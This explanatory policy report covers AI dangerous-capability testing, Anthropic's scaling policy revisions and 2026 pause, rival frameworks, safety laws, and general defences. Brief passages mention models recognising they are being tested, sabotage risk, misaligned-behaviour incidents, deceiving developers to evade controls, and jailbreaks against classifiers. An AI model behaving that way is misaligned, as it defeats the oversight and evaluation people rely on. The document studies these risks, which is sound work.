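A developer could run this test every year, get the same result each time, and have steadily less reason to feel safe. If the starting chance is 30%, the risk stays above the 5% limit even when the test raises no alarm.

Nobody knows the error rates of tripwire evaluations. Doctors measure how often a medical test detects a disease by trying it on patients they know to be ill. AI testers have no model known to be capable of guiding a novice to a working weapon, so a detection rate like 80% is a guess. They do have plenty of weak models, so they can estimate the rate of false alarms more easily than the rate of missed dangers.

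### The grey zone in practice: ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, though it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its earlier models had all had the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons.

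The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that a model released soon might. Anthropic built classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the very large file of weights. These measures use some computing power, and the classifiers sometimes block harmless questions.

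Anthropic left open the possibility of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, the safeguards became routine, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with the same level of protection. It treated the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new kinds. It is also becoming uncertain whether models have reached the next threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that they had not reached it.

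### A trial that could have settled it

The laboratory trial with 153 novices is the closest anyone has publicly come to a limit eval for this threat. It ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off, and the others had only the internet.

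| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks means very little, because only nine people finished them. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

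The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The earlier arithmetic shows that a negative result from such a trial is only weak evidence that AI has no effect. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or has no effect. If the trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if there were no effect, a negative result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

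The trial's results may also overstate or understate the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, so even the nine who finished were far from able to make a weapon. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph to the model. A determined attacker might use it much better. The trial is the best available evidence about laboratory work with 2025 models, but it leaves the question Anthropic faced in May 2025 largely open.

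Smaller studies are also inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two of them. In an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both used models that are now very old.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 necessary elements, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though it acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was far from the rest. That conclusion is too strong, because a small trial with one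 extreme result can easily miss a real effect and so can't rule out that both models help.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handled the same doubt

OpenAI made a similar decision to Anthropic's in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. As a precaution, it treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, which is set below the critical level.

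All three companies responded to uncertainty by being more careful, but they labelled the uncertain cases differently. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a model the stricter treatment before they knew whether it was dangerous. This protects the public if the model is dangerous, but someone who sees only the label can't tell whether the company found a danger or was taking a precaution. Google DeepMind's separate alert level makes that distinction clear, but it is easier to ignore, because a company can still say that a model at the alert level has not reached the level that matters.

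### Automating AI research

The last capability in Karnofsky's table, speeding up AI research, is now in the grey zone too. It should be easier to test than weapons capabilities, because a developer can watch its own staff use the model every day and doesn't need a harmless substitute for the real task. But research takes months to produce results, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress is due to AI.

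In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy would have required a similar analysis if the model had crossed the threshold, so the company again took a precaution before it was certain whether the threshold had been crossed.

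Anthropic later changed the definition, clarifying in April that its new threshold referred to AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, progress will not double.

A clearer definition still left doubt about whether models had crossed a warning threshold, even among reviewers who had seen far more evidence than the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, using extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

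### When a test stops being informative

An easy-to-run test loses its value once every strong model does well on it, which testers call saturation. Anthropic reports that within a year its models went from scoring below leading experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above them. Low scores had been reassuring, but nearly all of the models would now trigger an alarm.

Suppose a saturated test sets off an alarm for 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, an alarm raises that chance only to about 11%. The developer then needs a harder test, and the hardest ones are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out almost six months later. At METR's current doubling rate, models' time horizons would more than triple in that time. Limit evals can therefore back up saturated tests only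 if testers prepare them well before they are needed.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of these tests start from a list of dangers. Karnofsky kept the list short by mostly considering abilities that some humans already have and could use while working remotely. This makes the threats concrete enough to test, but it would leave out an ability with no human counterpart unless someone had already thought of it and found a way to measure it. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models depends on eight claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. That claim is especially hard to test because nobody knows to look for the missing threats.

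Evaluators can search for capabilities without deciding beforehand what they are. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the scientist, invented tasks for another, the subject, which could be a copy of the same model. The scientist also wrote instructions for each task and a way to score the answers. The system archived tasks that were sufficiently different from earlier ones, and the scientist drew on the archive to invent more. The researchers then grouped the tasks to see where the subject was surprisingly strong or weak.

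This kind of search can test far more tasks than human testers can, and it may find an odd ability that they would never have thought to check. But it is limited to tasks that the scientist can generate and the system can mark. A month-long attempt to manipulate an organisation is harder to mark than a puzzle or short program. Somebody also has to notice the dangerous abilities in a long archive of mostly harmless tasks, which may be difficult. The method is therefore better for suggesting new tripwires than for showing that a model is safe.

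Incident reports are the other main source of warning about unlisted dangers, and an incident can be informative even if nobody predicted it. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models' misaligned behaviour from very low to low after disclosing several incidents. Its tests had not led it to make that change earlier.

How useful incident reports are depends on how the harm begins. With fraud, the first victims alert their banks, and most of the possible damage can still be prevented. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident could be the catastrophe. Reports also depend on someone noticing what happened and being willing to disclose it. Anthropic's extra ASL-3 monitoring checks for attempts to get help with a few kinds of weapon, so it is much less likely to catch a kind of misuse that nobody has described.

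## Staged commitments by AI developers

An alarm protects people only if the developer responds to it. In a staged commitment, the developer decides in advance how to respond by making a series of if-then commitments. Each is a promise that if a model reaches a threshold, the developer will hold it back until the promised safeguards are ready.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on a date

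Suppose two managers at an AI company disagree about whether a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon will exist within five years. One is nearly sure it will, and the other puts the chance at 5%. They will struggle to agree on how much to spend on the problem now, but they can probably agree not to release such a model without strong protection against misuse. If the protection would cost $100 million, the sceptic expects the promise to cost only $5 million, because the sceptic thinks it will probably never take effect. The worried manager expects it to cost nearly the full amount and thinks that is worth paying.

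Staged commitments work less well when a safeguard takes a long time to build. If it takes three years, the company can start early, which requires sceptics to accept work now that seems unnecessary to them, or it can start when a model reaches the threshold and hold that model back for three years. A promise to delay can make up for a short lead time, but only if the company is able to keep it. The promise also covers only the company's own models, so a rival may release a model with the same capability during the delay.

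A commitment needs five parts, and vagueness in any of them gives the developer a way out. Anthropic's promise about biological weapons, as it stood in May 2025, had all five:

| Part | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon |
| Required safeguard | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
| Deadline | Before release |
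| Consequence of missing it | No release until the safeguards are ready |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy |

The consequence is the hardest part of a staged commitment to rely on. When a company promises to delay a model that reaches a threshold, the delay is a remote possibility and the company gains some trust by promising it. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has paid to train it, customers are waiting, and rivals may be about to release their own. The people who would suffer from the delay can often rewrite the promise.

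A delay by one developer may also reduce risk less than expected, depending on how its competitors react. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model, for a total risk of about 5.9%. If one of them holds back, the total falls to 4.0%. But if the other two rush to win its customers and their risk rises to 3% each, the total returns to 5.9%. If they instead take the delay as a warning and halve their risk, the total falls to 2.0%. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about which reaction is more likely.

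### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with safeguards for each. In the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

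The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

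Anthropic also kept changing the details. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records three changes that show how hard it is to write such promises in advance:

- **October 2024.** The first version required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need them. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing.
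- **March 2025.** Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come grouped in levels.
- **May 2025.** Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by obtaining a stolen copy.

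The October change was reasonable, since a threshold chosen in 2023 was bound to be partly a guess. The May change is harder to judge because Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet it. Its argument is plausible for novices, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the company had learned something or had found the standard too difficult.

### What version 3.0 changed

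Anthropic replaced most of its earlier policy on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version dropped the general promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

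The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Security against theft by the most capable states is now mainly a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, but it no longer promises the much stronger ones that later models might need.

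Anthropic retained some promises to delay, which depend on its competitors. They apply once the company has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
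| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| At least one is close behind and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and is probably the most likely situation. A close race with a careless rival is also when the danger is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

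Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company can change. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve it. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

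Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July 2026 with version 3.4. Much of the work has gone into defining that one threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare it crossed if AI is doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years previously did. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement, the same as two normal years.

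### Karnofsky's account of what worked

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its version, and led the rewrite. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary halt to AI development was never a main goal.

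Karnofsky's main example of the policy's success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The policy required strong resistance before Anthropic could release a model past the biological threshold, so researchers prioritized classifiers that block dangerous requests. Installing them required help from many teams that had other work to do. Engineers had to keep the classifiers fast and cheap, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and companies that sold access to the models had to run the same checks. A public goal with a clear consequence for missing it made it much easier to get their help. Karnofsky is still unsure whether this protection was worth so much of the company's attention.

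Karnofsky considers the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, especially in limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant preventing theft of the model weights even by skilled employees with permission to use them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that the company could probably have met without the new limits. He worries that concentrating on the weights took effort away from many ordinary improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

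Preparation for ASL-4 went badly. People generally understood this level to require protecting model weights from state-backed attacks, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that standard in time without pausing or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the threshold was further away than it seemed.

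The promise also gave staff a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because announcing that it had would have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. This is a serious problem for any staged commitment, because the harsher consequences that make a promise more impressive also make the evidence less trustworthy.

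### Whether distant targets produce preparation

Karnofsky concludes that a company prepares best for an ambitious but achievable target, and poorly for a distant, abstract one. His account supports this, but ASL-3 was closer, clearer and easier to reach than ASL-4, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

NIST's post-quantum standards were a more distant target than ASL-4, yet they were ready when the warning came in December 2026, so distance is probably not the main obstacle. But NIST had a concrete target, because it could ask for algorithms based on problems that a quantum computer should be unable to solve and reject any that researchers broke. It also had no product to hold back while it worked.

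Vagueness seems to cause more problems. ASL-3 security was an immediate target, yet it caused confusion because people interpreted it differently. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. By March 2025 the company had also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, so staff had no agreed description of the tests that would trigger new safeguards or of the safeguards themselves.

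The first results of the new approach are encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find them. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. But this is a single goal, which Anthropic chose partly because it already had a technical plan, and the company judged the result itself.

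Choosing goals because they are achievable can also leave dangers unaddressed. If nobody knows how to protect a model from a determined government, the company leaves that protection out of its plan, although the danger is the same. The largest unobserved capabilities are likely to need safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, so a company could meet every goal in its Roadmap and be no better prepared for those capabilities.

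A better approach would be to break the distant target into steps that developers can start on now. Anthropic's plans already include "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security. These projects can make progress even if the final standard is out of reach, as long as the company funds them for several years and does not drop them for easier work.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

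Critics called the change a broken promise. Anthropic's own wording supports that charge, because it had publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Defenders can argue that the exception had always made the promise conditional, but Anthropic dropped the promise before the exception applied, when no rival had yet forced it to choose between stopping and falling behind.

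Karnofsky answers that waiting would have been worse. If Anthropic had abandoned the promise only when it became hard to keep, other companies would have learned that they could do the same. Keeping it until then would also have continued to distort the tests. He accepts some of the blame for letting people believe that the company could not go back on the promise.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks, which they consider the best choice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

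This argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about safety. As they acknowledge, a company that would have been embarrassed to release a dangerous model can now publish a report admitting the danger and release the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They would have liked Anthropic to promise minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, which would have been fairly cheap and easy to check.

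Their other criticism is that if only regulation can stop a race between companies, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since partly met this criticism by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

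### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

The new policy had its first real test within nine months, when Anthropic stated in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it only expects.

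Acting on expectations is sensible when the evidence comes late or is inconclusive. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Zinner reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, and no test of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish that from the threshold of 2.

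The announcement is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company assesses itself more honestly when the answer won't force it to stop. But it isn't conclusive, because the models had also improved and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. The announcement was also easy to miss, as Zinner found no separate one in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects, or when. Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold would mean in practice.

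On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was close to what it had stopped promising to do. According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next one.

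Karnofsky had not expected any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Whether this slowdown is significant is debatable, since time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks at METR's doubling rate. He had also expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist and to encourage its rivals. Investors, at least, did not seem alarmed. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. It is too early to know how competitors will respond.

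The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do next time, because a pause that depends on its leaders' judgement can end when their judgement changes. Amodei still considers halting AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company draws others into a faster race by competing for the lead.

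The episode also exposed a gap in staged commitments, which usually set conditions for one model at a time. If a company's research is accelerating, each model may pass its tests while new models arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. Anthropic seems to have recognised this before the pause, since its October Roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, EconoTimes, 2026).

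### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy already contained a similar exception, so both companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did well before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

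The OpenAI framework has a separate list for dangers that might need a threshold later, such as models that hide their abilities or work independently for long periods. The list lets the company record dangers it cannot yet test for. But OpenAI gives a danger a full threshold only once it is measurable, so the company's commitments are weakest for the least understood capabilities.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and expanding its approach to models that might resist human control. It carries out a detailed safety review before releasing a model that reaches a critical level. The company has also said that following its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

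The frameworks do poorly when outsiders compare them with risk management in other dangerous industries. In late 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to say how much risk they would accept, or which capabilities would make them pause. They also lacked a systematic way to look for risks they had not already identified.

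These scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic weakened its written promises in February, yet it paused in November. But outsiders can see the written frameworks before a crisis, and most of the frameworks contained little that outsiders could hold a company to.

### What the law requires for risks not yet identified

Three laws now build on these voluntary frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also have a process for identifying other risks, and their testing should include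 open-ended work that looks for unexpected behaviour. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to requiring companies to look for unspecified threats. A regulator will find it much harder to judge the quality of a company's search than to confirm that it took place.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A harm that nobody foresaw, or that happened in some other way, could fall outside the law's coverage however large it was.

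The reporting rules in SB 53 partly make up for gaps in companies' frameworks. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and these can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar requirement with a 72-hour deadline. Such reports could reveal a danger that no company's framework included, if the first incident is small enough to learn from.

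SB 53 also makes it harder for developers to abandon a promise quietly. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement may matter less for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because, as Williams and Freund note, the company has a separate document for its legal duties. The state would presumably judge Anthropic by that document, leaving the more ambitious goals in its Roadmap voluntary.

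The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. The White House said in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors usually check a company against a standard, so they are most likely to find problems that its writers anticipated. Amodei reports that the accord also encourages companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could notice a strange result during ordinary work, before anyone had written a test or threshold for it.

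A speed limit would help in another way, because it applies to every new model, including one with a capability nobody has thought of. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is long enough for automated tests and some expert probing, but much too short for a trial like the laboratory one with novices, which took months.

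## Defences that do not depend on naming the threat

A speed limit on new models would also give people outside the AI companies more time to prepare. Some of their preparations, the threat-agnostic defences, would be useful whatever the next model can do. A measure qualifies if it would help even if the predicted threat never came and a different one did.

Britain's pandemic planners had mainly expected influenza, so Covid-19 tested whether their preparations would work against a different disease. Between 2006 and 2013 the government spent £424 million on Tamiflu, a drug that works against influenza but not against coronaviruses. The masks and gloves in its stockpile were useful straight away, though the planners had left out gowns.

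Even a good general defence works against only some threats. Masks don't help against a cyberattack, and replaceable cryptography helps against almost any attack on an algorithm but not against a stolen password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives DNA synthesis screening as an example of resilience. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous sequences, which works equally well whether the customer got help from an AI model or a textbook. But screening could miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any known one.

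Here is the same test for ten other measures:

| Measure | Would still help against | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Any attack that exploits memory errors | Faulty logic, stolen passwords |
| Isolation of systems | Most break-ins, and AI agents that misbehave | An attacker who finds a flaw in the barrier |
| Fast patching | Any software flaw that someone has reported | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
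| Tested recovery | Cyberattacks, faulty updates, fires | Theft of secrets |
| Respirators | Nearly any airborne germ, and smoke | Germs that spread through food, water or insects |
| Air filters and germ-killing light | Most germs in indoor air | Infection by touch or outdoors |
| Sequencing of all genetic material | Any germ with DNA or RNA | Poisons, and outbreaks where nobody takes samples |
| Incident reporting | Any harm that starts small | A first incident that is already a catastrophe |
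| Emergency authority | Anything officials can close or switch off | Copies outside their reach |
| Rehearsed response | Any crisis that needs the same people and skills | A crisis for which no remedy exists |

### Computing

Programs written in older languages such as C can read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors to take control of a computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by rejecting faulty code before it runs or stopping the program when an error occurs. Google moved most new Android code to such languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It left most of the old code alone, since rewriting a working system is expensive and can introduce new mistakes.

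Isolation puts barriers between programs or networks, so an attacker who breaks into one part still has to break into the next. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how barriers slowed GLM 5.3 when it attacked Firefox. The model used one flaw to change memory inside the browser but could not read the user's files. To get further, it had to combine that flaw with another that nobody had published. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a stronger model might have succeeded. Barriers also use resources. In 2018 Google estimated that putting each website in its own process raised Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13%.

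Fast patching closes a known flaw before attackers can use it. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, but every infected hospital trust was running unpatched or unsupported software. Releasing updates quickly is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers.

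Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues gave GLM 5.3 up to 48 hours to turn published Firefox fixes into an attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome get weekly updates, which may be too slow. The researchers recommend that developers keep a fix private until they are ready to distribute it. Factories and utilities have a harder problem, because they may have to stop equipment to update it.

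Recovery means restoring systems from backups, and it is reliable only if staff have practised it. In 2024 the security company Sophos surveyed organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks. The median cost of recovery was $3 million where the attackers had also damaged the backups and $375,000 where they had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an eightfold gap suggests that protecting backups saves a lot of money. Backups require duplicate storage, and realistic practice takes staff time and interrupts work.

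### Biology

Masks and respirators filter germs from the air people breathe, so nobody has to identify the germ first. In a large trial in Bangladesh, giving out masks and encouraging people to wear them raised use from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic Covid-19 infections fell by about 11% in the villages that received surgical masks. Reusable respirators seal against the face and protect the wearer much better than surgical masks. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask cuts exposure tenfold. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion before storage and training. They also have to be in the right place when an outbreak starts, and people have to keep wearing them.

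Cleaning indoor air demands less of the public. Filters trap particles, while far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which damages germs but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that five lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%, even as the researchers kept releasing more bacteria. This is weaker evidence that the lamps would reduce infections, because people also catch diseases at close range and in rooms without lamps. An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in care homes, published in 2025, found no clear fall in respiratory infections in its main analysis. The lamps also produce some ozone, and fitting them in millions of buildings would be expensive.

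Ordinary medical tests look for a particular germ. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases. An unknown virus may show up as a relative of a known one, or as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common every week. A hospital laboratory in San Francisco has used the method on spinal fluid for years. Of 220 infections diagnosed in one group of patients, doctors found 48 only through sequencing.

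Detecting an outbreak in sewage is hard because nearly all the genetic material comes from something else. If one fragment in 10 million belonged to a new virus, and analysts needed 100 viral fragments to be confident, they would have to read a billion fragments. If they waited until the virus was ten times as common, they would need to read only 100 million, so earlier warnings cost more. Sequencing only provides a warning, so its value depends on how officials respond.

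### Institutions

A good incident reporting system accepts reports of any harm, including kinds nobody has a category for. In 1999, after US doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine, officials suspended its use within a year of its approval. Later research put the risk at roughly one in 10,000, too low for the earlier trials to establish. Such a system is fairly cheap, but someone has to separate the real warnings from coincidences. Open-source programmers already have this problem with AI-generated reports of software flaws, many of them worthless.

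Emergency authority lets an official act before anyone fully understands the danger. On 11 September 2001, US air traffic managers ordered all civilian aircraft to land before they knew how many planes hijackers had taken. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The government closed the airspace for two days, and Congress later gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could suspend access only because it ran the models on its own servers. Officials can misuse emergency powers, which is a reason to make them expire quickly.

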